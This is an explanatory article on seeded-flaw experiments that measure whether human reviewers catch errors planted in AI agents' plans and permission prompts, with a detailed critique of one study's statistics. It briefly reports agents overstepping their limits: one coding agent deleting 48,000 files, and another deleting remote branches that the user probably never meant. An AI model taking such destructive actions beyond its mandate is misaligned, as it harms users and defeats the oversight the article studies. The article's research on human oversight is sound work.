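# Seeded-flaw experiments: whether people catch errors planted in AI agents' plans

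## What is a seeded-flaw experiment, and why is one needed?

A seeded-flaw experiment tests how well people check work. Researchers plant a known error in a document, a program or a request, give the work to reviewers, and count how many notice the error. In research on AI agents, the work is a proposal that states what the agent is about to do, and a person can allow or refuse it.

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser, a file system or a payment service. It is built on a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. Because an agent acts rather than advises, its mistakes can take effect at once. In *'I broke something'*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported on a coding agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, leaving little time for anyone watching to step in. Many agents therefore pause before they act to ask for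 the user's permission, which is called an approval request. The request may cover a single action, such as a command that deletes a folder, or a plan, which is the list of steps the agent says it will take. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, calls a request about a single action a permission prompt.

Several coding agents have a "plan mode" for the second case. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) describes how it works in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The agent reads the relevant files, traces dependencies between parts of the program, and drafts a plan that lists the files to change and how to change them. The developer can revise the plan before any code changes. xAI's *Plan Mode*, the manual page for a similar feature in another agent, recommends planning for unclear requirements and high-impact restructuring, but not for renames or obvious bug fixes.

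These plans can be long. Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, screened 36,710 software projects on the code-hosting site GitHub and found 85 saved plan files. The files averaged 178 lines and 876 words, but 66 of them came from one project, so the averages may reflect one team's habits more than plans in general.

According to Anthropic's documentation, when Claude Code presents a plan, the first option is normally "Yes, and use auto mode", which has a second AI model review the agent's actions in the user's place. If the user picks it, the plan may be the last thing they are asked to approve before the work is finished.

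### One plan, five flaws

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on the team's shared drive by removing files that nobody has opened for two years, and to leave the Contracts folder alone. The agent proposes a six-step plan.

1. List every file outside the Contracts folder that nobody has opened for two years.
2. Send the list to the team, and take off any file that someone wants to keep.
3. Copy the remaining files to the backup disk.
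4. Check that every copy opens.
5. Delete the originals from the shared drive.
6. Tell the team which files have gone and where the copies are.

This plan is sound because it respects the user's one restriction and allows a file to be recovered if somebody needs it later. At least five kinds of small change could spoil it.

| Kind of flaw | Change to the plan | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong step | Step 1 lists files *created* more than two years ago | Old files that the team uses every week land on the list |
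| Unsafe action | Step 5 deletes every folder that contains a listed file | Current files vanish, and no copy of them exists |
| Missing step | Step 4 is absent | A failed copy comes to light only after the original has gone |
| Ignored constraint | Step 1 no longer leaves out the Contracts folder | Contracts disappear from the drive |
| Needless step | An extra step has the agent summarise every listed file | The job takes longer, but nothing is lost |

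The wrong step and the unsafe action are visible to anyone who reads the plan closely. The missing check and the dropped Contracts exclusion are harder to see because they are omissions, and every remaining line looks reasonable. A reviewer can find the dropped exclusion by comparing the plan with the request. The request doesn't mention checking copies, so the reviewer has to know that copies sometimes fail to find the missing check. Real constraints can be even harder to see. One developer whom Felder and colleagues interviewed described a plan that overlooked a network restriction, recorded deep in another team's internal wiki, that made the proposed design impossible.

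The unsafe action closely resembles a case that Anthropic adapted from its log of agent misbehaviour for *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

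Three of the five kinds also appear in one of the few experiments that plant flaws in written plans. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) used missing steps, incorrect steps and irrelevant extra steps because earlier research had found that language models make these errors. Their list also includes steps in the wrong order, but none of their five tasks contained that error. An example in the shared-drive plan would be deleting the originals before copying them.

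### Why approval rates do not settle the matter

Companies that run agents already know how often users say yes, but approval rates alone don't show how closely users are paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. Hughes's earlier article put the approval rate for prompts at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

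The 97% approval rate could come from people who click without reading, or equally from people who read everything and find little to object to. Anthropic concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous and that users refuse 30. The approval rate is 97% whether attentive users refuse exactly the dangerous 30 or inattentive users refuse 30 at random, stopping about one dangerous command and letting 29 through.

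The general relation is short enough to write out:

refusal rate = prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false alarm rate

Prevalence is the share of proposals that contain a flaw. The detection rate is the share of flawed proposals that reviewers catch, counting a refusal as a catch, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound proposals they wrongly refuse. A company can calculate the left-hand side from its usage records, but all three quantities on the right are unknown, and many combinations of them give the same total.

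The 39% looks more encouraging, but it does not establish that users scrutinise plans more than prompts. Anthropic takes it as a sign that they do, which may be right, but one problem is that users often refuse a plan just to continue the conversation. The refusal option in Claude Code reads "No, keep planning" and lets the user say what to change, according to Anthropic's documentation. A developer who has a new idea, or who forgot to mention something in the original request, will choose it even when the plan contains no error.

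A plan also gives users more to disagree with than a single command does. If a plan made sixteen separate points, and each were as likely to draw a refusal as one permission prompt (3%), users would refuse about 39% of such plans. This calculation assumes the points are independent, which real ones are not, but it illustrates how the gap between 3% and 39% could arise even if people read plans and prompts equally closely.

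Approvals are no easier to interpret. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) studied HULA, a coding system that the software company Atlassian built for its own engineers. HULA drafts a plan for a work item, an engineer reviews it, and HULA then writes the code. Over two months it produced plans for 527 items, and engineers approved 433 of them, or 82%. But engineers could edit a plan or have HULA rewrite it before approving it, so the 82% is not the approval rate for first drafts. The study also counted engineers who did not go on to the next step as having dropped out, so the remaining 18% may include both cases where the engineer found a serious error and cases where the engineer simply stopped.

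Other results from the same study suggest that engineers could approve a plan without thinking it was right. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues surveyed 109 people who had used HULA as far as the coding stage. Only 41% agreed that its planned changes matched the work item accurately, though some of the others were neutral. HULA went on to generate code for 376 items, and engineers submitted the code for colleagues' review for 95 of them. Perhaps many engineers approved a plan to see the code it would produce, intending to judge the code instead.

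Interviews also support this. Six of the ten practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed described skimming plans, capping the time they spent on them or passing straight through the review. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work later or expected to inspect the result. One spent under five minutes on a plan and then read the resulting code line by line. Another said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". These accounts are direct evidence that some approvals involve little reading, but they come from ten people recruited through the researchers' own contacts, and we can't use them to estimate what share of flawed plans people approve.

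### What planting a flaw adds

An experimenter who plants the flaw knows which proposals are bad, which can't be determined from the usage figures. Suppose 100 people review the shared-drive plan without step 4, and another 100 review the sound version. If 40 of the first group object to the missing check and nobody in the second group objects to anything, the detection rate is 40% and the false alarm rate is zero. The experiment measures both rates directly, but it can't measure the prevalence of flaws in everyday use because the experimenter chose how many to plant.

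To run such a test, researchers must decide who reviews, what task the proposal serves, what the proposal looks like, which flaw it contains, which sound items appear alongside it, and what counts as noticing. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, for example, the reviewers were 214 people recruited through the online platform Prolific. The tasks were five pieces of office writing, including an analysis of product reviews and a clean-up of city-council minutes. For each task, a language model had produced a plan and a draft text based on it. The researchers fixed both in advance so that everyone judged the same material.

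The reviewer needs to know enough about the task to have a fair chance of catching the flaw. Someone who has never made a backup may not notice the missing check in the shared-drive plan, however carefully they read it. The reviewer also needs to see the request, because without it nobody could tell that the Contracts folder was off limits.

The flaw has to be believable. Nearly everyone would object to an absurd step, so testing one would reveal little about ordinary review. Ghosh and colleagues avoided obvious blunders and wrote errors that could plausibly arise when an AI misreads a task or reasons incompletely. Three of their five plans contained exactly one error each, and the draft that accompanied each flawed plan repeated its error. Participants could therefore notice the error in either the plan or the draft, so the experiment tested how people review the two together.

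Their other two plans, including one for a short warm-up task, had no planted errors. Without sound plans, a reviewer who rejects everything would appear to catch every planted flaw, and researchers could not see that this reviewer cannot tell good plans from bad.

The definition of noticing a flaw affects the numbers more than any other design choice. The simplest rule counts a refusal as a catch. Anthropic used this rule when 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command among their permission prompts. Under it, someone who refuses the shared-drive plan because they dislike step 6 gets credit for a flaw they never saw, while someone who spots the missing check but approves the plan anyway gets none. Ghosh and colleagues instead asked for written comments and compared them by hand with the known error, so participants got credit only if they identified the problem. Writing comments takes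 more effort, and being asked for them may also prompt people to look harder than they would at work.

Few studies have planted flaws in written plans. Ghosh and colleagues remark that users' evaluation of AI-generated plans has received little attention, even as more products display such plans. Most of the large experiments test single actions or finished code. A permission prompt shows the user one action, whereas a plan may bury the bad step among dozens of good ones. Finished code can be long too, but a developer can run it to see whether it fails. The shared-drive plan can't be run until somebody approves it, and the files would be gone by step 5.

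## How is the catching of a seeded flaw measured?

A checker with a high detection rate can also raise many false alarms. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five language models checked restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The models rejected about 99% or more of the faulty recommendations. But when the evidence did not state which restaurant each customer review described, they also rejected 39% to 60% of the correct ones, depending on how detailed an account of the work came with the recommendation.

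### Sensitivity and caution

Some reviewers catch more flaws because they are better at telling flawed plans from sound ones, and others because they are more willing to object. Signal detection theory, a model from the psychology of perception, separates these two explanations. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues for using it to study how people oversee AI, because overall performance can hide how much evidence a person needs before deciding.

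The model supposes that each plan gives the reviewer an impression of how wrong it looks. Impressions of sound plans vary around one average and impressions of flawed plans around a higher one, both following a bell curve with the same spread. The reviewer flags a plan when the impression passes a threshold. If H is the detection rate ("hits") and F the false alarm rate, then

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

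The function z(p) gives the point on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, that has a proportion p of the curve below it. So z(0.5) is 0, and smaller proportions give negative values. The sensitivity d' (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the two averages, which is zero for someone who can't tell flawed plans from sound ones. The criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages. Reviewers with a positive c need strong evidence before they object, while those with a negative c object readily.

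Suppose a reviewer reads 200 plans, of which 40 are flawed, and flags 24 of the flawed plans and 16 of the 160 sound ones. Then H = 0.6 and F = 0.1. Since z(0.6) is about 0.25 and z(0.1) is about −1.28, d' is about 1.5 and c is about 0.5. The table compares this reviewer with two other invented ones.

| Reviewer | Flawed plans flagged (of 40) | Sound plans flagged (of 160) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
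| Lenient | 24 | 16 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Wary | 36 | 64 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Flags nine plans in ten at random | 36 | 144 | 0 | −1.3 |

The wary reviewer catches 12 more flaws than the lenient one but also raises 48 more false alarms. The two have the same d' and differ only in their threshold. The random reviewer has the same detection rate as the wary one but can't tell flawed plans from sound ones.

Chen and colleagues used these measures to interpret a fall in accuracy. The models' accuracy was 80% when recommendations came with no account and 70% when they came with the most detailed one. The models' ability to detect errors hardly changed (d' went from 2.4 to 2.7), but they became more inclined to report one (c moved from −0.94 to −1.58).

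The formulas can fail in small experiments, because z is infinite when a reviewer catches every flaw or raises no false alarms. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026), which describes tests of how well job candidates work with AI, uses a standard correction that adds one half to the numbers of hits and false alarms and one to the numbers of flawed and sound plans. After this correction, a perfect score gives a d' of about 2.1 on three flawed and two sound plans, but about 5.0 on 40 flawed and 160 sound plans. One therefore can't safely compare d' between experiments that gave people very different numbers of plans.

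### When flaws are rare

The lenient reviewer in the table flags 40 plans, and 24 of them (60%) really are flawed. Now suppose that only 1% of plans are flawed and the reviewer performs exactly as before. Among 1,000 plans there are 10 flawed ones, of which the reviewer catches 6. The reviewer also flags 99 of the 990 sound plans. Only 6 of the 105 flagged plans, or about 6%, are flawed. If p is the prevalence, the general formula is

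share of flagged plans that are flawed = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

A user whose objections come to nothing 94% of the time might reasonably become slower to object. How much slower depends on what the mistakes cost. In a simplified version of the rule that Peh and colleagues give, which ignores the benefits of correct decisions, a reviewer should object when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a flawed plan as from a sound one, where

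β = (share of sound plans ÷ share of flawed plans) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

Suppose a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. If 20% of plans are flawed, the optimal β is 0.4, and a reviewer with a d' of 1.5 does best by catching about 91% of the flaws and refusing 43% of the sound plans. If only 1% are flawed, the optimal β rises to 9.9, and the same reviewer does best by catching about 23% of the flaws and refusing 1% of the sound plans. A low detection rate can therefore be a sensible response to rare flaws, apart from people's tendency to overlook things they seldom see.

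Experiments tend to contain many more flaws than this. Three of the five plans that Ghosh and colleagues used contained an error, as did half of the recommendations in the test by Chen and colleagues. Participants who sense that errors are this common will probably object more readily than they would at work.

### Noticing, naming, refusing and repairing

The detection rate depends on which of several possible responses the experimenter counts as a catch. If the experimenter removes the copy-checking step from the shared-drive plan, a reader may feel that something is wrong without being able to say what. They may say that nobody checks the copies but approve the plan anyway. They may also reject the plan or put the missing step back.

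Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured several such stages in one experiment. They asked 36 people who knew some Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, one that no test, warning or error message reveals. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example supplied with the task would not expose the defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

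The researchers had usable results for 71 of these cases and traced how far the participant got in each.

| Stage reached | Cases (of 71) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 | 92% |
| Checked a risk that the task's requirements raised | 40 | 56% |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 49% |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 42% |
| Repaired it | 26 | 37% |

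Participants repaired two more defects by other routes, which brings the total to 28, or 39%. In five cases the evidence was on the screen but the participant did not see what it meant, and in four others the participant recognised the defect but failed to fix it. These percentages come from code that people could run, so they may not apply to plans, but a person can also read a plan carefully and look for the wrong thing.

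A reader may also miss a flaw because of the interface, for example when the screen does not show the user's request. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes between whether people have access to the signs of a problem and whether they can detect them.

Asking reviewers to name the flaw prevents lucky rejections from counting as catches. When the models in Chen and colleagues' test rejected a faulty recommendation, they named the requirement it broke 98% of the time. The high detection rate therefore reflected real catches, despite the false alarms. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) reports a similar result for AI models reviewing scientific code, where 295 of 308 rejections named the planted defect.

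Ghosh and colleagues count an error as missed if a person sees it but leaves it out of their written feedback, and people may be less thorough than AI models about writing down their reasons. They use the same comments to calculate two failure rates. *Overreliance* is accepting a flawed plan and draft, which corresponds to the miss rate, and *underreliance* is rejecting sound ones, which corresponds to the false alarm rate.

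### Plans with several flaws

When a plan contains more than one flaw, the catch rate for single flaws differs from the rate for whole plans. Suppose a plan has three flaws and a reviewer has a 0.6 chance of catching each, independently of the others. The reviewer has about a 22% chance of catching all three (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) and about a 94% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). A researcher who counts refused plans would therefore rate this reviewer much higher than one who counts fully corrected plans.

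Catching one flaw is enough to stop the plan temporarily. But if the agent then corrects only the flaws the reviewer named, the revised plan still contains, on average, about 1.1 of the original three flaws, and the reviewer may be less careful the second time.

In practice the catches are unlikely to be independent, because someone who skims the plan may miss all three flaws and someone who studies it may find them all. This dependence would raise the 22% and lower the 94%.

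False alarms accumulate in the same way. A reviewer who wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps, again independently, would reject about a third of sound 20-step plans. A per-step false alarm rate therefore isn't comparable to a per-plan detection rate.

### Estimating how many real flaws remain

Software engineers have also planted errors to estimate how many real ones a program contains. Pfleeger (1998), in *Software Quality*, credits this method to Harlan Mills, who described it in an IBM report in 1972. One member of a team plants a known number of errors, and the others find as many errors as they can. If the team plants S errors and finds s of them along with n genuine ones, the estimated number of genuine errors is

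N = S × n / s

Suppose a company plants 10 flaws in a set of plans, and its reviewers find 6 of them, along with 9 genuine flaws. If the reviewers found the same share of genuine flaws as planted ones, 60%, then the plans contained 15 genuine flaws, and 6 of those have not been found.

The textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) explains the weakness of this estimate by comparing it to counting fish. Wildlife officers tag 1,000 chub and return them to a lake. If anglers later catch 50 tagged chub and 300 untagged ones, the lake holds about 6,000 untagged chub. But the officers can't use the tagged chub to estimate the number of trout unless trout are equally easy to catch or the officers know how much the two differ. Similarly, planted errors can't be used to estimate the number of genuine errors unless both are equally easy to catch or the difference is known.

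The estimate can be far too low or far too high. If the company's reviewers find only 30% of genuine flaws, the 9 they found are out of 30, and 21 remain. If genuine flaws are easier to find than planted ones and reviewers catch 90% of them, the total is 10 and one remains.

Pfleeger also describes a method that needs no planted errors, in which two teams search the same program independently. If the first team finds 25 errors, the second finds 30, and 15 appear on both lists, then the first team found half of the second team's errors. If it also found half of all the errors, the total is 50. This method avoids unrealistic planted errors, but its estimate will be too low if both teams find the easy errors and miss the hard ones.

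Experiments on plan review measure how well people catch errors, rather than how many errors there are. But using the detection rate for planted flaws as the rate for real ones requires the same assumption as Mills's estimate, that both kinds are equally likely to be caught.

### Are planted flaws like real ones?

*Fault-Based Testing* recommends keeping planted program errors believable by choosing ones that the compiler accepts and only a few tests reveal. An error that makes almost every test fail poorly represents the errors testers are looking for.

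Researchers have written flaws for AI output in different ways. Ghosh and colleagues told a language model, GPT-4o, which type of error to put in each plan, then checked the results by hand. Peh and colleagues found that the model in their test refused to state a falsehood about the candidate's materials and sometimes explained why, which revealed the planned error to the candidate. They now let the model answer normally, then use a separate program to insert the error. Their errors are omissions and unsupported additions, which earlier studies found to be common in machine-written summaries. They also include true but surprising statements, so that a candidate gains nothing by objecting to whatever looks odd.

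*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) compared planted errors with natural ones in an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland. The 917 students could choose from five small tasks, such as counting the negative numbers in a list. They described the program they wanted, and a language model wrote it. If the code failed a set of hidden tests, the student received it with its natural bug. If the code passed, the system told the same model to plant a bug, such as counting each negative number twice. Before showing the altered code to the student, the system checked that it ran but failed the tests. In a small share of cases, it found no suitable bug and showed the correct code. The interface did not reveal which bugs were deliberate.

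Across 2,636 sessions, each one student's attempt at one task, students handled planted and natural bugs differently. When the first piece of code had a planted bug, they edited the code themselves in 68% of cases and sent the model a new request in 31%. With a natural bug, they edited in 45% of cases and sent a new request in 52%. This difference was clear in only two of the tasks. The first follow-up solved the problem 90% of the time after a planted bug and 51% after a natural one, a gap that appeared in all four tasks with enough data to test it. Among students who edited, the median change was 4 characters for planted bugs and 24 for natural ones.

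The way the bugs arose probably explains much of the gap. A planted bug always sat in code that had just passed every test, so a small repair was enough. Natural bugs often came from an unclear or mistaken request, and fixing them could mean rewriting much of the program. Pădurean and colleagues therefore warn against reading the gap as a causal comparison of difficulty. The scoring also raised the success rate for planted bugs. A new request counted as successful if the model's next answer was correct, ignoring any new bug the system then planted in it. When the earlier bug had been planted, the model had already shown that it could solve the task.

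Whatever causes the gap, though, it makes Mills's estimate wrong, because the formula works only if people fix planted and natural bugs at the same rate. If students faced 100 natural bugs and fixed 51, someone who knew only that they fixed 90% of planted bugs would estimate that there were about 57 natural bugs.

The result applies only partly to plans. The students already knew from the failed tests that something was wrong, so the study measured how well they repaired errors, not whether they noticed them. But plans, too, can be wrong in one place or throughout. If the check is removed from the shared-drive plan, restoring that one line fixes it. If the agent had taken "free up space" to mean compressing the team's current projects, all six steps might fit together and still serve the wrong purpose. An experiment that alters one step of a good plan does not test whether people notice this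 kind of misunderstanding.

Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones, because experimenters avoid the obvious blunders that real agents make. Difficulty varies widely even within one experiment. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants repaired the silent defect in 8% of cases on one task and 75% on another, a difference that had not appeared in the pilot. A study's average detection rate therefore depends heavily on which flaws its designers chose.

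### Warnings and disputed flaws

Experimenters also have to decide what to tell reviewers. Pădurean and colleagues warned their students that the model was likely to make mistakes and told them to read its code carefully. Ghosh and colleagues offered a bonus for high-quality feedback. Anthropic told its paid testers that they were being evaluated but not which behaviour it was measuring. Warnings and bonuses probably make people look harder than they would at work, but Anthropic's testers had less to lose from a bad command because they worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects.

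Dissanayake and colleagues' results suggest that suspicion might make a large difference to how many defects people repair. They told participants from the start that the automatic checks covered only basic functions. After three tasks, they showed participants how their solutions had done. Participants repaired 28% of silent defects before this feedback and 51% afterwards. One said that an unexpected failure had made them think there might be "a trap in the questions". Practice could also account for some of the improvement.

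The experimenters' answer key determines what counts as a flaw, and the key can be wrong. *Fault-Based Testing* planted errors in a short program that one of its authors used regularly and believed to be correct. While the paper was being written, the program was found to contain a real fault already. A reviewer who reported that fault in an experiment would have been marked as raising a false alarm.

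This happened on a larger scale in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research*, whose test set contained 65 planted defects and 69 changes without one. Three of the AI reviewers rejected changes from the second group a total of 113 times. The answer key counted these rejections as errors, but most of the objections identified real weaknesses in the code or its tests. Judging whether an agent has exceeded its instructions is even harder, because users disagree about what they allowed.

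Researchers can reduce the problem by having reviewers explain each refusal and checking the explanations against the material as well as the answer key. Under Peh and colleagues' rule for doubtful cases, a disputed point does not count against the candidate until the person responsible for the test has ruled on it. That ruling then applies to everyone who raises the same point later.

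## Do people notice errors planted in an AI writing assistant's plan?

The most direct test is the experiment Ghosh and colleagues ran in July and August 2025. They planted errors and tried to help people find them with a cognitive forcing function, an interface step that makes users answer a question or reason about the AI's output before they can go on. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos give checklists and diagnostic time-outs as examples. Their own experiment, with 199 people, compared three forcing designs with two simple explanations of an AI's advice. The forcing designs reduced overreliance more than the explanations did, but people gave the most effective designs the worst ratings.

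In that earlier experiment, people made decisions with an AI's help. Reviewing a plan is more demanding because the reviewer has to judge whether the AI is approaching the whole task in the right way.

### The tasks and their flaws

All 214 participants did the same five writing tasks in the same order. The plan for the warm-up had four steps, and the other plans each had six.

| Task | Source material | AI's draft | Planted flaw |
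|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Library notice (warm-up) | 22 words | 45 words | None |
| 2. Report on reviews of an app | 971 words | 521 words | Incorrect step |
| 3. Essay in favour of importing prescription drugs | 944 words | 651 words | None |
| 4. Summary of city-council minutes | 592 words | 510 words | Missing step |
| 5. Summary of a news article | 465 words | 118 words | Irrelevant extra steps |

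In Task 2, participants played a researcher who had to tell a product team what users thought of a productivity app. Most of the plan was sensible. It called for sorting the reviews by theme, finding the points that came up often, and choosing quotations to support each insight. The flaw was step 5, "Emphasize commonly cited positives and prioritize general usability improvements". Of the 27 reviews in the paper's appendix, 18 contain a complaint, often about notes that fail to sync or reminders that disappear, but the draft described a "largely positive user experience" and mentioned only "minor friction points". A participant could catch the error by questioning step 5 or by comparing the draft with the reviews.

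Task 4 asked for a summary of the key decisions, discussions and action items from a council meeting, for the mayor to read. The plan had no step for action items. As with the dropped Contracts exclusion in the shared-drive plan, a reviewer could find the gap only by comparing the plan with the request. But the minutes mostly record a vote to close an alley so that a local company could expand, and they contain little that counts as an action item. A careful reviewer might have noticed the omission and decided it was harmless.

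The Task 4 draft also contains errors the researchers did not list. It calls the vote unanimous and has the public works director assuring the council that "due diligence" had been done, neither of which appears in the minutes. Someone who reported only these errors would have found real mistakes but missed the one the researchers listed.

The flaw in Task 5 is more a matter of taste. The article reported new research on when Anne Frank died, and the summary was for the executives of the Anne Frank House, who wanted the latest findings. Two of the plan's six steps were unnecessary. One sorted the article into themes, and the other stressed Anne Frank's resilience and the importance of her diary, which these readers already knew about. The summary still included the new finding, so missing this flaw made the text less focused.

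### How people reviewed the plans

For each task, participants read the request and the source material, then clicked a button to see the plan, followed by the draft. They rated how ready the plan and draft were for use, from 1 to 5. The next step depended on which of four groups they were in.

- **No prompt** (60 people): they clicked "Proceed".
- **Assumptions** (45 people): they picked at least one step of the plan and identified what the AI had assumed in choosing it, either from a list of options or in their own words.
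- **WhatIf** (50 people): they picked the step they thought most critical and described what would happen if it failed or changed.
- **Both** (59 people): they answered the Assumptions questions and then the WhatIf questions.

Neither kind of question had a right answer. Everyone then rated readiness again and wrote feedback on how to improve the plan or draft, or entered "No feedback".

The researchers counted participants as accurate if their feedback named the planted error on a flawed task or reported no error on a sound one. This rule can be hard to apply because the instructions asked for improvements and told participants they would be judged on the quality of their feedback, which encourages suggestions even when a plan is fine. A coder then has to decide, for example, whether asking for a livelier opening to the library notice amounts to rejecting it. Ghosh and colleagues report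 how often two coders agreed on a separate set of answers about critical thinking, but give no such figure for the scoring of errors.

Overreliance, the acceptance of flawed work, presents a similar difficulty. If a participant complained that the council summary was too long but did not mention action items, they missed the planted flaw without exactly accepting the work. This is clearly a failure under the definition of accuracy, but it is less clear whether it counts as overreliance. The two measures could diverge if many people objected for the wrong reason.

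The four groups also ended up different sizes. The researchers assigned people to them in turn, which should have produced nearly equal numbers, and they attribute the differences to people dropping out. If each group started with about 60 people, roughly 15 left the Assumptions group and 10 left the WhatIf group, while almost nobody left the other two. The people who stayed in the Assumptions group may have been more persistent than average. Extra work can't be the only reason people left, though, because the group that answered both sets of questions lost hardly anyone.

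The groups also had a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05) in "need for cognition", a person's motivation to engage in effortful thinking. This matters because Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing functions were more helpful to people with a high need for cognition.

### What the raw results show

Ghosh and colleagues chart the rates for each group and describe their order in the text. The table gives that order and accuracy figures from a second, statistically adjusted analysis, which ranks the groups in the reverse order.

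| Group | Raw accuracy | Overreliance | Underreliance | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Highest | Lowest | Lowest | 33% |
| Both | Second | In between | Second lowest | 42% |
| No prompt | Third | In between | Highest | 52% |
| WhatIf | Lowest | Highest | Second highest | 58% |

In their abstract, the researchers write that the Assumptions questions "most effectively reduced overreliance". The raw results support the narrower claim that people in the Assumptions group accepted flawed work less often than people in the WhatIf group (χ² = 10.25, corrected p = 0.008). The χ² statistic measures how far the two groups' results differ from what would be expected if the questions made no difference, and the correction allows for the six possible comparisons among four groups. With this many judgments per group, a χ² of this size corresponds to a gap of roughly 15 to 20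 percentage points.

But neither group differed reliably from the people who got no prompt, so "reduced" implies an improvement over ordinary review that the raw results do not establish. The WhatIf group had the highest overreliance, and the gap between the two groups may exist partly because the WhatIf questions distracted people from the error.

However, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. The Assumptions group made 135 judgments of flawed work and the no-prompt group made 180. If about half of these judgments were wrong, the two groups would have to differ by about 11 percentage points to reach the usual threshold of p = 0.05, even before the correction. A forcing function that prevented one miss in twenty would be worth having, but an experiment of this size would probably not detect it.

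The p-value of 0.008 for the one reliable difference in overreliance may also be too low. The χ² test treats the two groups' 285 judgments as independent, but they came from 95 people who each reviewed three flawed plans, and someone who skims one plan is likely to skim the next. If the correlation between one person's judgments were 0.3, for example, the corrected p-value would be about 0.07.

Overall accuracy followed the same pattern. The Assumptions group was more accurate than the WhatIf group (χ² = 7.20, corrected p = 0.04), and no other pair of groups differed reliably. The groups also did not differ reliably in underreliance, which means rejecting sound work. Only two tasks measured underreliance, and one was the warm-up, whose 45-word draft gave people little to object to.

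Accuracy varied more clearly between tasks. It was generally lower on the three flawed tasks than on the two sound ones, which means people missed planted errors more often than they saw errors in sound work. Accuracy differed reliably between every pair of tasks, so some planted errors were easier to catch than others.

The Assumptions questions also led more people to change their readiness rating than the "Proceed" button did (corrected p = 0.03), but this difference was no longer reliable once the researchers adjusted for individual differences. A changed rating was not necessarily more accurate, since a participant could lower the score of a sound essay or raise the score of a misleading report.

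The ratings do not support another claim in the abstract, that participants found the WhatIf questions most helpful. People who answered both sets of questions rated them more helpful than either of the other groups did, and the ratings for Assumptions and WhatIf did not differ reliably. The questions did not noticeably increase the workload people reported for the tasks as a whole.

### Why the adjusted analysis contradicts the raw results

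The adjusted analysis probably dealt with the problem of repeated judgments. It used a mixed-effects logistic model, which estimates the chance of a correct judgment while accounting for the task, each person's general tendency to be right, and traits measured in a survey beforehand. The accuracy figures in the last column of the table are this model's predictions.

In this model, the odds of an accurate judgment (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were less than half as high in the Assumptions group as in the no-prompt group (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002). The model also estimates higher accuracy on flawed tasks than on sound ones. Both findings are the opposite of the raw results, yet Ghosh and colleagues describe the two analyses as consistent.

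Adjustment is a poor explanation for the reversed task results. It can sometimes change the order of groups, for instance if one group happens to contain more careful people. But here every participant completed every task, so differences between people can't account for the differences between tasks, and adjusting for who the participants were should not reverse the results.

A more likely explanation is that the model's outcome was coded backwards, with 1 standing for a wrong judgment instead of a right one. That single mistake would reverse the results for both the groups and the tasks. Parts of the appendix suggest this happened, because the researchers' interpretations make sense only if a lower number is better. They report the lowest predicted accuracy for the Assumptions group, then conclude that the questions made people less likely to misjudge whether errors were present. They also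 interpret an odds ratio of 0.66 for people who changed their readiness rating as a sign of fewer mistakes.

Scores on "actively open-minded thinking", a willingness to consider evidence against one's own views, also suggest that the coding may be reversed. People who scored higher on this trait had lower accuracy in the model as printed, but if the coding is reversed, they had higher accuracy, as one would expect. Need for cognition fits less well, because reversing the coding would make people who enjoy hard thinking slightly less accurate, but that effect was weak (p = 0.07).

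The appendix also contains evidence against a reversal. Its formula assigns 1 to a participant who "correctly identified an error" and 0 otherwise, and its summary repeats that the Assumptions group had the lowest accuracy. Taken literally, the formula would give everyone a 0 on the sound tasks, which had no planted error to identify. That would explain why accuracy was higher on the flawed tasks, but not why it was lowest in the group with the least overreliance.

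The published results aren't enough to tell whether the coding is reversed. If it is, the Assumptions questions more than doubled the odds of an accurate judgment compared with no prompt, raising predicted accuracy from 48% to 67%. That would be better evidence for the forcing function than any of the raw comparisons, though it would concern accuracy on all five tasks, not just overreliance. If the coding is correct, the same questions made people considerably worse at reviewing.

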